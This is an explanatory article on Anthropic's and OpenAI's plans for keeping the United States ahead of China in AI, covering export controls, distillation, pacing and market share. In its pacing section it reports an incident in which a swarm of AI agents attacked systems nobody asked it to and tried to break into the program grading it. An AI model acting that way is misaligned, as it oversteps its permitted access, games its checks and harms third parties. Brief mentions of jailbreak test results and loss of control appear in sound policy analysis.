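# Plans for advanced AI that rely on the United States and its allies staying ahead of China

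## What it means for an AI plan to depend on a democratic lead

In an entente strategy, a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in very powerful AI and uses it to set terms for everyone else. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, described such a plan under that name in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Anthropic has since argued for a version of it in its policy papers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has its own version, which puts more weight on building American AI and spreading it abroad. Both versions aim to keep the United States and its allies ahead of China.

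Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An AI model is a large program whose behaviour comes from training on data. It is general-purpose if the same model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering medical questions and planning a research project. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, are close behind.

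### Why developers expect AI to shift the balance of power

The plans start from a forecast of "powerful AI", which Amodei defines as a model that outperforms a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, uses a computer as a remote employee would, and works on its own on tasks that take days or weeks. The hardware that trained the model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a statement after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic compared the arrival of such systems to a new state appearing on the world stage. It said this might happen by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly would by 2030.

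A government that had such a system while its rivals had none could design better weapons, coordinate swarms of drones, break into computer networks and plan its diplomacy more skillfully than any human staff. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), doubted that even nuclear weapons would reliably protect other countries, since powerful AI might find ways to track missile submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. At home, the government could also use AI for surveillance and repression, which dictatorships otherwise need people to carry out, and people sometimes refuse.

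Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, gives a current example. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and chain them together without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic argued, the Chinese state would have been the first to use it and could have attacked American infrastructure with it.

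China is the named rival because, in Amodei's account, no other country combines strong AI companies, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state to the same degree. Anthropic adds that only China and the United States have well-funded laboratories trying to build the most advanced AI. Both criticise the Chinese Communist Party and say that they respect the Chinese people. Amodei ranks the party first among those who might misuse powerful AI to seize or hold power, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies. He concedes that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to include the last group.

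### Where the word "entente" comes from

Most of *Machines of Loving Grace* is about what could go well, such as cures for diseases and faster growth in poor countries. The entente strategy appears in a section on peace and governance, where Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself. He offers the strategy as his "current guess" at a remedy. The coalition would seek an advantage, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

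The coalition would use that advantage to build military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick, and to offer a share of AI's benefits, which he calls the carrot, to countries that support its strategy of promoting democracy. He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would grow isolated, until they did better by accepting the same bargain than by continuing to compete. Amodei calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved. In this passage he refers to authoritarians and adversaries without naming China, though he does name it in his January 2026 essay.

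"Entente" is French for an understanding, and English readers know it mainly from the alignment of Britain, France and Russia before the First World War. In a footnote, Amodei credits the label to a forthcoming paper of that title from RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on defence, and says the paper lays out roughly the same strategy. RAND does not appear to have published anything under that title, so people quote Amodei's text. In *The Hopium Wars*, a rebuttal published in the same month as Amodei's essay, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark credits the term to both Amodei and RAND and reports that others privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

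RAND's later publications do not support treating the entente strategy as the organisation's own position. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) describes six archetypal strategies that the United States could draw on. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that Washington put avoiding strategic disaster first, however the technology develops on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Frelinger and Mueller state explicitly that theirs is not a strategy for winning.

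### Four things called "the lead"

A "clear advantage" in AI could be an advantage in several things, and people who write about the lead often don't say which they mean.

The capability lead is how far the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. Analysts usually give it in months. If a Chinese model can do in November what an American model could do in May, the lead is six months. In May 2026, Anthropic put the lead at several months or more.

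The compute lead is the computing power available to American and allied developers divided by that available to Chinese developers. Developers use computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips, to train AI models, run them and do research on them.

Adoption at home means how widely and how well a country's companies, public agencies and armed forces use AI. A country with slightly worse models could benefit more than its rival by using them sooner, and Anthropic accepts that China might make up for weaker models in this way. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* goes further and treats adoption as the main contest. It argues that American security officials are training for a sprint to AGI when they face a "diffusion marathon", a long effort to spread AI through the economy.

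The last of the four is share of the world market, meaning whose models, chips and data centres other countries build on. Price matters a lot, so a cheap system that is good enough may gain more share than the best one.

Anthropic's scheme is similar. The company names model intelligence, domestic adoption and global distribution as fronts of the competition, and considers intelligence the most important. It treats compute as an input to each. It also adds resilience, a country's ability to stay politically stable through the economic upheaval, but then leaves it aside. Anthropic rejects the idea of a race with a finish line, which puts it closer to the RAND paper on that point than its talk of a commanding lead might suggest.

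A country can lead on one of these four measures without leading on the others, and a policy that helps with one may hurt another. In the future that Anthropic fears, China still makes few advanced chips, but its models trail by only a few months, its government and industry make better use of AI, and its cheap systems are winning customers in poorer countries. Selling American chips to China raises the American share of the world market but shrinks the compute lead. Amodei considers the second effect far more important and opposes the sales outright.

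### How chips become a lead in capability

Developers need chips to train models, run them for customers (inference) and try out new methods. The supply chain for the best chips runs almost entirely through the United States and its partners. Nvidia and other American companies design them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their circuits, and South Korean and American firms supply much of the memory. Anthropic grants that China has first-rate researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, but says the country lacks chips. Chips are also physical objects, so a government can count them and stop them at a border far more easily than it can stop an idea.

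The tool for maintaining this lead is export controls, which are laws that restrict the sale of advanced chips, and of the machines that make them, to named countries. The controls on chips limit how much computing power Chinese developers can buy now, and the controls on machines limit how much China can make for itself later. Smugglers can get around the controls by carrying chips into China, and Chinese companies can do so through remote access, which means using restricted chips over the internet in a data centre outside China. When Anthropic published its paper in May 2026, American law covered chip sales but not remote access.

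Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, also threatens the lead because it lets the new model gain some of the other's abilities cheaply. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic objects to what it calls distillation attacks, in which Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts, put questions to an American model in bulk and train on the answers. If this works well, a follower can stay close in capability with far less compute, and chip controls will protect the lead less than their supporters hope. Distillation itself takes computing power, so Anthropic expects tighter chip controls to hinder it too.

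Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable successors, makes the timing of a lead matter more. More chips already let a developer run more experiments and find better methods. Once models run the experiments themselves, a developer with better models and more chips improves its models faster, and the improved models speed up the next round. In 2024 Amodei expected this loop to have a smaller effect than people might imagine, because of limits other than intelligence, such as the speed of physical experiments. By January 2026 he was warning of a "runaway advantage" for whichever country enters the loop first. On that view, a lead of a few months at the right moment could become permanent, so a temporary advantage might be enough.

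### Seven conditions

For a plan of this kind to work, seven things have to hold.

1. The lead has to be real. The coalition's models must be clearly better than China's when AI becomes strong enough to affect the balance of power, and the people relying on the lead need a fair idea of its size.
2. Export controls have to hold, against smuggling and remote access in the short run and against Chinese chipmaking in the longer run.
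3. Rivals must not copy the models. Distillation is one route. Another is theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough chips can use to run it. A third is the leak of research methods. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights themselves, so a lead cannot rest on those.
4. Governments have to help. Washington must write the controls, pay for their enforcement and keep them in place, and the allies that make chips and machines must go along. Amodei wrote that the strategy would take close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments. Allies bring more than factories: RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* (2025) points out that they can open or close their own markets and help to shape technical standards.
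5. China must neither sabotage nor attack. A government that expects to fall behind for good might strike at data centres, cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan or go to war. The strategy works only if Beijing holds back from all of these until the coalition's bargain looks better than resistance.
6. The leader has to use its time for safety. The buffer is the time a leader can give to safety before the follower catches up, and it does no good if the leader spends it on going faster. The alternative is pacing, which means deliberately developing more capable models below the fastest possible speed so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for this in September.
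7. The leader has to stay democratic. AI lets a few people do what once took an army or a police force, and that holds in Washington too. Amodei's rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence except where doing so would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home altogether.

A developer has the most control over safety because it decides how carefully to train a model, how hard to test it and whether to hold it back. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Commercial competition limits these choices, since if a company slows down alone, another American company may overtake it long before a Chinese one does.

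A developer can only partly prevent others from copying its models. It can close fraudulent accounts and guard its weights, but it cannot make distillation illegal, and Anthropic asks lawmakers to do that. A developer also has only partial control over the capability lead, because it does the research but gets its chips from other companies and cannot control the speed of Chinese progress.

A developer can influence export controls and other government actions only through persuasion. Courts, legislators and voters determine whether a democracy remains one, although a company can refuse some uses of its models. Amodei suggests that AI companies publicly commit not to stockpile military hardware in private or use their products as propaganda. A developer has almost no say in China's response, which the Chinese government will decide in light of what the US government threatens and offers.

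## Anthropic's case for a lead held by denying chips

Anthropic developed its argument for keeping advanced chips from China over about two years, mostly in essays by Dario Amodei. In October 2024 he described what democracies could do with a lead. In January 2025 he argued that access to chips would determine who had one, and a year later he suggested using part of the lead for safety. In May 2026 Anthropic put the lead at 12 to 24 months. In September 2026 Amodei called on American developers to slow down, so long as they stayed ahead of China.

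### An offer to the rest of the world

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei doubts that AI will favour democracy by itself. He doesn't expect trade and rising incomes to spread democracy either, because American policymakers made that assumption about China twenty years ago and were wrong. He concludes that democracies must be ahead when powerful AI arrives and must use their lead deliberately.

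The coalition's military superiority and shared benefits concern relations between countries, but Amodei also hopes that AI will weaken autocracies from within. Democracies with the best AI could offer people information services that a dictatorship has no technical means of blocking. He imagines everyone carrying an AI adviser as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Milošević government in Serbia and has written about how to break a dictator's control over a population. Better mental health and education would also help, since both are associated with lower support for authoritarian leaders.

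This makes the bargain harder for an autocrat to accept. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary on the essay, describes AI's benefits as a sweetener to stop autocracies from competing, after which the democracies would use the same technology against them. A government that took the offer to survive might lose power because of it, and Amodei does not explain why it would agree. The best reply is that the coalition doesn't need the autocrats' consent at the start. It makes the offer to everyone else first, and every country that joins leaves the holdouts with fewer partners and a stronger opponent. On this reading, even a short lead could be enough if the coalition wins over most of the world before the lead runs out, though that is a lot to do in a short time.

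### Why cheaper models made chips more important

A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3, which it said had cost $6 million to train, and then R1, which added step-by-step reasoning. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. The releases seemed to undercut the plan, because withholding chips from China might look pointless if a company could come close to the best American models for so little money. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, based on what he called three dynamics of AI progress.

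Scaling laws describe how models improve as developers put more resources into training them. In Amodei's illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. Each further gain of 20 percentage points requires a tenfold increase in training cost.

Meanwhile, developers keep finding more efficient methods, which Amodei calls shifting the curve. A method that doubles efficiency gets the 40% score for $5 million instead of $10 million. He guessed that the cost of a given level of performance was falling about fourfold each year. In 2020, his team had estimated a yearly factor of 1.68 from better algorithms alone. Developers still spend as much as before, or more, and train a better model, because a smarter model is worth so much to them.

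Occasionally developers also find a new kind of training to scale up, which is a paradigm shift. Until 2023 they mostly trained models on more and more text from the internet. In 2024 they began adding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Everyone was still spending little on this second stage, so raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. For a while several companies could get similar results, and DeepSeek built R1 during that period.

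By this reasoning, DeepSeek's low cost was roughly as expected. After about a year of normal progress, a model as good as the leading American ones should have cost three or four times less to train. V3 was also somewhat worse than those models, a gap Amodei valued at another factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower would have been on trend. The $6 million also covered only one training run. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, which he put within a factor of two or three of what the major American developers had. He took this as a sign that DeepSeek was very good and had not yet run short of chips. In an interview with ChinaTalk soon afterwards, he said it was the only Chinese company able to build models at or near the frontier, alongside three to five American ones.

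Amodei expected the shortage to come later. He thought that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and that it would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have enough chips. If Chinese companies did too, the world would be bipolar, with powerful AI in both countries.

Amodei did not expect a bipolar world to stay balanced. China could probably direct more of its talent and capital to military uses, and it has a large industrial base, so it might come out ahead even with AI no better than America's. If China could not get the chips, the world would be unipolar, at least for a time, because only the United States and its allies would have such advanced models. They might then use those models to build still better ones and make their lead durable. In a footnote, Amodei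 added that he wanted to keep China from military dominance, and that everyone should get the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

This argument works even if some chips get through, as long as export controls stop China from getting millions of them. Amodei thought smugglers could hide a $1 billion trade but would struggle to hide a $10 billion one.

The same cost trend limits what denying chips can achieve, though. If costs fall fourfold each year, a model that takes $30 billion to train takes less than $500 million three years later, and a country with far fewer chips can afford one like it. Denying chips to China delays powerful AI there but doesn't prevent it, so the case for denial depends on what the democracies do with the delay. They could use it to win other countries over, as in the 2024 essay, or to get so far into recursive self-improvement that China can't catch up.

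### A buffer to spend on safety

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei proposes another use for the delay. He admits that building AI carefully takes time, which conflicts with staying ahead of autocracies. But he calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company refused to build it, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He does not see how anyone could persuade those countries to stop when so much money and military power is at stake and there is no way to enforce an agreement.

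Amodei thought a "slight moderation" in AI development was possible. Democracies would refuse to sell chips and chipmaking tools to autocracies, which would slow the autocracies' progress by a few years. The democracies could then spend some of those years building AI more carefully and still win comfortably. Chip controls don't stop American companies from racing one another, so Amodei also wanted industry standards and regulation. Without them, the companies could use up all the time the controls had gained. In January 2026 these rules were mostly missing, and Amodei complained that American policymakers had largely rejected Anthropic's proposals on both chips and regulation.

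Amodei stressed the timing of chip sales. He wrote that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity and that powerful AI would very likely arrive within those years, so chips sold now would reach China when it was least able to replace them. Supporters of sales say that exports help America win by spreading its technology around the world. Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings.

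Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic a month earlier, had made the narrower and more defensible claim that chips and chipmaking tools were the most significant *controllable* factor that could let China close the gap. Talent and energy may matter as much, but the US government cannot deny China its own engineers or power stations. Chhabra also told the senators that in September 2025 Anthropic had stopped serving companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners were based in restricted regions such as China. No other frontier developer had done so.

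Amodei thinks a balance of power in AI would not be enough. Two blocs with equal AI might deter each other, but each could still use it to repress its own people, who would have no comparable means of resisting. He therefore wants a coalition strong enough to contain autocracies and limit how they use AI at home.

A coalition that strong could turn the same tools on its own citizens. Amodei compares AI in the hands of democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He doubts that existing law is enough to prevent mass surveillance at home. For example, the US government could probably record every conversation in public without breaching the Constitution, and AI could transcribe the recordings and work out most citizens' loyalties. He would support new civil-liberties laws against this, perhaps even a constitutional amendment.

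He does not rule out fully autonomous weapons or AI advice on strategy, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. His main fear about the weapons is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. As a safeguard, he suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive. He also wants an international taboo that treats some large-scale uses of AI for surveillance and propaganda as crimes against humanity. Most of these limits would need new laws or treaties that do not yet exist, but Anthropic already supplies AI to defence and intelligence agencies in the United States and allied countries.

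### A target of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's *2028* paper of May 2026 turned the argument into a policy programme. It argues that the political systems in which people build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use everywhere. It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human officers could not manage. It also cites the Chinese armed forces' purchases of commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic expects each new capability to reach the battlefield within weeks. It also expects better models to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI would spread to other technologies.

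Another reason Anthropic wants a large lead is safety. It argues that if Chinese companies are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. Anthropic also believes Washington will have more influence over AI safety in China if it negotiates from far ahead. Better models attract customers too, which is partly why Anthropic considers model intelligence more important than adoption, distribution and resilience.

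Anthropic thought that prompt action could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In its first scenario this has happened and the lead is still growing. When an American company makes an advance as large as Claude Mythos Preview, China doesn't match it until 2029 or 2030. All the frontier laboratories are American. Chinese AI companies have few customers outside a small group of autocracies, and defenders in the democracies use the best models to keep Chinese hackers out of their networks. The lead also helps to sustain itself, because more countries want to join the leading coalition, which enlarges the market for American AI, and talented researchers keep moving to where the best work is. Washington gains leverage over Beijing on AI and trade. This is a more commercial version of Amodei's 2024 plan, with exports of American AI where he had written of distributing its benefits. In the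 second scenario Washington fails to act, and Chinese models stay only a few months behind.

The cost trend that Amodei described in 2025 gives a rough idea of the chip advantage such a lead would require. If costs fall fourfold each year, a Chinese developer with a quarter of its American rival's computing power can match today's American model in one year, and one with a sixteenth needs two years. In general, if the American developer has R times as much computing power, the delay is log R / log 4 years. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times China's compute, which gives a delay of 21 months, within the target. But this calculation assumes that China's computing power stays constant. If Chinese developers also quadrupled theirs every year, the delay would shrink to about 10 months, and copying would shorten it further. Anthropic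 would answer that a leader with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods first, which lengthens the delay.

Anthropic's three requests to policymakers follow from this. It wants them to close the loopholes in chip controls by acting against smuggling, remote access and gaps in the rules on chipmaking equipment, and to put more money into enforcement. It wants a law clarifying that distillation attacks are illegal, and help for American companies in detecting them and sharing information. It also wants the government to promote American AI abroad, so that other countries build on it before cheaper Chinese systems get established. None of these measures would require developers to test their models more or train them more slowly, and the companies in the first scenario don't slow down either. The lead grows in Anthropic's preferred future, whereas it would shrink if developers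 used it as a buffer for safety work.

*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a rebuttal in ChinAI, a newsletter about Chinese AI, mocks Anthropic's timetable for transformative AI. At the start of 2025 Amodei expected it within one or two years. In 2026 Anthropic was writing about 2028, and people who work on AI governance have been hearing "two years away" since at least 2017. This objection has weakened since May, because AI now does much more of the work of improving AI. ChinAI's other objection, that Anthropic assumes new capabilities spread almost immediately, is harder to answer. If armed forces could put new capabilities to use within weeks, there would be little need to treat adoption as a separate front in the competition, yet Anthropic accepts that a country with slightly worse models could win by adopting them better.

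### Slower, but still ahead of China

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving too fast for political institutions, which he compared to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. By September, he wanted AI development to slow down.

Amodei gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could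 take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of harm.

He had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Researchers now had plenty to study, and he believed an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

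His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei's model is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
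2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination raises legal difficulties, so they need help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can, while taking seriously the problem of verifying that everyone complies.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises a passage in which Amodei says democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, he argues, those projects could overtake them. The Chinese developers might then lose control of their AI, or they might keep control and be able to dominate the democracies militarily, for instance with drones.

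Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but thinks that Amodei leaves out most of the argument, including which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A better model does not produce drones without minerals, factories and trained units. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of forgetting, whenever the subject is China, that AI might escape human control. This isn't quite fair, since Amodei's warning covers Chinese developers who lose control as well as those who keep it. The criticism is stronger when applied to the United States, because building AI first doesn't make a country more secure if it can't control what it built.

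Amodei has not softened his position on chips. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that he told CBS News in the month of the essay that he had "a hawkish position on China". In Part 2, published in November, he again called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. During 2026, however, he came to think that more slowing was possible. In January he hoped for a slight moderation and saw no way to get authoritarian governments to hold back. By September he wanted a deliberate slowdown that might gain a year or two, and his plan now included talks with those governments.

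Part 2 is more specific about China. Amodei describes the third step as American coordination with China on AI safety while the United States keeps its export controls in place, and he welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. According to the summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he answers the worry that China would exploit a slowdown by arguing that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. In his plan, tighter controls and slower American development support each other, because the further the controls hold China back, the more time American developers can take. The plan also requires the United States to ask Beijing for cooperation while trying to hold back China's AI industry.

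In the rest of Part 2, Amodei proposes the common legal framework that he had found missing in January. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, the government could block a company from training a model as well as from releasing it under the proposal. In September Amodei had also considered capping the computing power that companies use for research into new capabilities. He now prefers to hold back any model that crosses a capability threshold without matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making models safer.

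### Whether American leadership is safer

All of these texts assume that the world is safer if American companies build powerful AI first. Anthropic's evidence for this in May 2026 was mostly about misuse. Of 13 top Chinese laboratories, only 3 had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested models with a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Kimi K2.5, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also refused dangerous requests far less often than American frontier models. Chinese companies also often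 publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

The jailbreaking result is the strongest of these. The gap between 94% and 8% is too wide for the details of the test to explain, although the result covers only one technique and one Chinese model from 2025. The count of published evaluations is weaker evidence, because a laboratory can test without publishing and Anthropic gives no matching count for American companies.

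Two trends could narrow the gap. Anthropic itself says that more researchers in Chinese laboratories and policy circles now worry about the risks of AI, though by May 2026 this had not brought safety practice there up to the American level. Chinese companies also seem to be withholding the weights of their best models. Their reasons may be commercial, but users cannot retrain a model without its weights, which makes any safeguards harder to remove.

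Anthropic's figures don't measure whether developers can control their own models, and the American record on this is poor. The incident that alarmed Amodei involved OpenAI's agents, and he says similar but less severe ones had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This doesn't show that American developers are more careless than Chinese ones, because the Americans have the most capable models and so are likely to meet such problems first, and a Chinese company might have kept a similar incident quiet. But Amodei's plan depends on American developers using a lead to be careful. By Anthropic's estimate, they were at least several months ahead in May, and by September Amodei thought the whole industry was going too fast. Part of the pressure to move fast comes from competition among American companies, which chip controls don't reduce.

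Anthropic and OpenAI have since shown some restraint. Parekh reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a frontier model to improve future ones, and that OpenAI has disclosed that it paused the training of its most capable models in September. Both measures are voluntary, and either company could drop its own if a competitor got close. Amodei wants Congress to make such limits binding. OpenAI has also called for shared limits, but its proposal includes no role for government and no means of enforcement.

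## OpenAI's case for a lead held by building and spreading American AI

OpenAI's plan for staying ahead of China relies more on building and selling AI than on withholding it. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, argued for this approach in a newspaper article in July 2024, three months before Amodei's essay on the entente strategy. OpenAI based requests to the White House on the idea in March 2025 and started a business programme around it that May. By November 2026 it was also asking developers to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes.

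### "No third option"

Altman wrote in the Washington Post that the world had to choose between AI developed by the United States and its allies, who would share its benefits widely, and AI controlled by authoritarian governments, who would use it to keep and expand their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He argued that America was ahead but might not stay there, because authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake it. *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) reports that he pointed to China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. He warned that authoritarian governments could force companies in the United States and elsewhere to hand over users' data and build new cyberweapons of their own.

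He called for a coalition led by the United States, and for four steps:

1. Strong security, so that the coalition keeps its lead.
2. Far more infrastructure, from data centres to power plants.
3. A "commercial diplomacy policy", which would cover export controls and the rules for foreign investment in AI.
4. New ways of setting global norms for AI. One of his models was ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names.

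Outcomes other than Altman's two are possible. Both blocs could end up with powerful AI, governments could agree to limit it, or people could lose control of it, whoever built it. Altman's article, as Ma describes it, simply rules these out. His argument could still hold if they were very unlikely or tended to turn into one of his two. Amodei later tried to show something like the second when he argued that a world with two AI powers would not stay balanced.

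### What OpenAI means by "democratic AI"

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for ideas for a national AI plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, replied on 13 March with proposals to help "democratic AI" prevail over AI built under the Chinese Communist Party. He defined democratic AI by three principles:

- a free market with fair competition;
- freedom for developers and users to direct their AI tools as they see fit, provided they follow clear safety standards and answer for it when they don't;
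- no government use of AI to amass power, control citizens, or threaten or coerce other states.

This definition describes how a country uses AI and doesn't require elections, so a monarchy could in theory qualify. The third principle also fits badly with the military pressure in Amodei's entente strategy. OpenAI doesn't oppose military work, and in the same submission it offers to build custom models for national security agencies. But it doesn't make military pressure part of the bargain with other countries.

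Lehane credited China with four advantages. Its government can quickly gather data, energy, engineers and money, including money to build a chip industry. It can use the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure projects abroad, to push poorer countries into adopting Chinese AI. Chinese developers would gain if American states passed burdensome AI laws, because such laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. They would also gain if courts or legislatures stopped American companies from training on copyrighted works.

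The last two are complaints about American law. OpenAI had commercial reasons to want those laws changed, and newspapers and authors were already suing it over copyright. The complaints could still be valid, since Chinese developers probably would ignore American copyright. But Lehane went much further, saying that without the right to train on copyrighted works "the race for AI is effectively over". He didn't estimate how much worse American models would be without them.

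Lehane described the American lead as "not wide" and narrowing, but gave no figure for it in months. His evidence was DeepSeek's R1, which he rated no better than several American models. Amodei had looked at the same release two months earlier and found its cost roughly on trend. Both readings can be true, since a follower can keep up by moving along the trend, but they support different policies. Amodei stressed the chips that China would soon lack, while Lehane listed China's capacity to build its own chip industry among its strengths.

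According to one rule of thumb in the submission, intelligence grows roughly as the logarithm of the resources used, which matches the scaling laws that Amodei described. If intelligence is k log R, where R is resources and k is a constant, a developer with ten times its rival's resources is ahead by k log 10, however large both budgets become. OpenAI also believes that the economic value of intelligence rises faster than exponentially, so a fixed gap should become more valuable over time, which supports denying chips as much as selling AI.

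Another rule gives more support to OpenAI's emphasis on selling. Lehane wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every 12 months. He cited an even faster drop in the price per token (a word or piece of a word), which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. If prices fall that fast, a Chinese company a year behind can offer last year's best performance for very little money. Many customers need nothing better, so a lead in capability would not be enough to keep them.

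### Three tiers of countries

OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers of the AI diffusion rule, an export rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025, but move many more countries into the top tier.

| Tier | Countries | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| I | American allies, and other countries that commit to democratic AI principles and pose little risk of letting chips leak | No national cap on computing power. In return, strict security, no Huawei chips, and no ties to the military or intelligence services of Tier III countries |
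| II | Only countries with a record of letting controlled chips or other American technology reach Tier III | Tighter controls and a clear path to Tier I. Buyers who meet Tier I security standards and accept extra safeguards could still get advanced chips |
| III | China, a few countries aligned with it, and any country under an American arms embargo | No access to democratic AI systems. Strict chip controls, which could extend to chips for large-scale inference and to parts for chipmaking and data centres |

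OpenAI therefore also supported denying technology to China. Its terms were strict, and some went beyond the controls then in force. It differed in wanting the rest of the policy to spread American AI. Lehane wrote that export controls should restrict the flow of technology to China and also ensure that America is "winning diffusion", with as much of the world as possible building on American systems.

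He explained this with two terms from sales planning. The total addressable market is the whole world apart from China and its few allies. The serviceable addressable market is the set of countries that prefer to build on "democratic rails", OpenAI's metaphor for the chips, data centres and models underneath. The US government's job would be to get as many of those countries as possible to commit. A supporter of denial would judge the policy by how little computing power China has, while OpenAI would also count the countries that run on American AI.

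### Why market share would count as part of the lead

OpenAI argues that customers abroad would strengthen the United States. *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) argues that the country whose models are most widely adopted shapes the standards that others follow. OpenAI also expects a network effect, in which developers who use the same tools keep improving them for one another, as happened with the Linux operating system. Lehane said that investors had hundreds of billions of dollars ready for AI infrastructure, and that the money would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party if America moved too slowly. He proposed a compact among allies to share capital and supply chains, and coordinated bans on Huawei chips, which would leave China with fewer customers.

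Lehane also gave a security reason, warning that it would be risky to build DeepSeek's models into a power grid or a telephone network because the Chinese Communist Party could compel the company to manipulate them and cause harm. By the same logic, a country that runs on American AI depends on American companies and on the US government that regulates them. OpenAI treats that dependence as benign, but a foreign government might not.

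Market share helps more when it is hard to switch. Data centres last for years, and engineers get used to the software for one company's chips, so a country that buys American hardware will probably stay with it for a while. Models are easier to replace. A government can run a Chinese open-weight model in a data centre full of Nvidia chips, which leaves the United States with the hardware sale but little influence over the AI people use.

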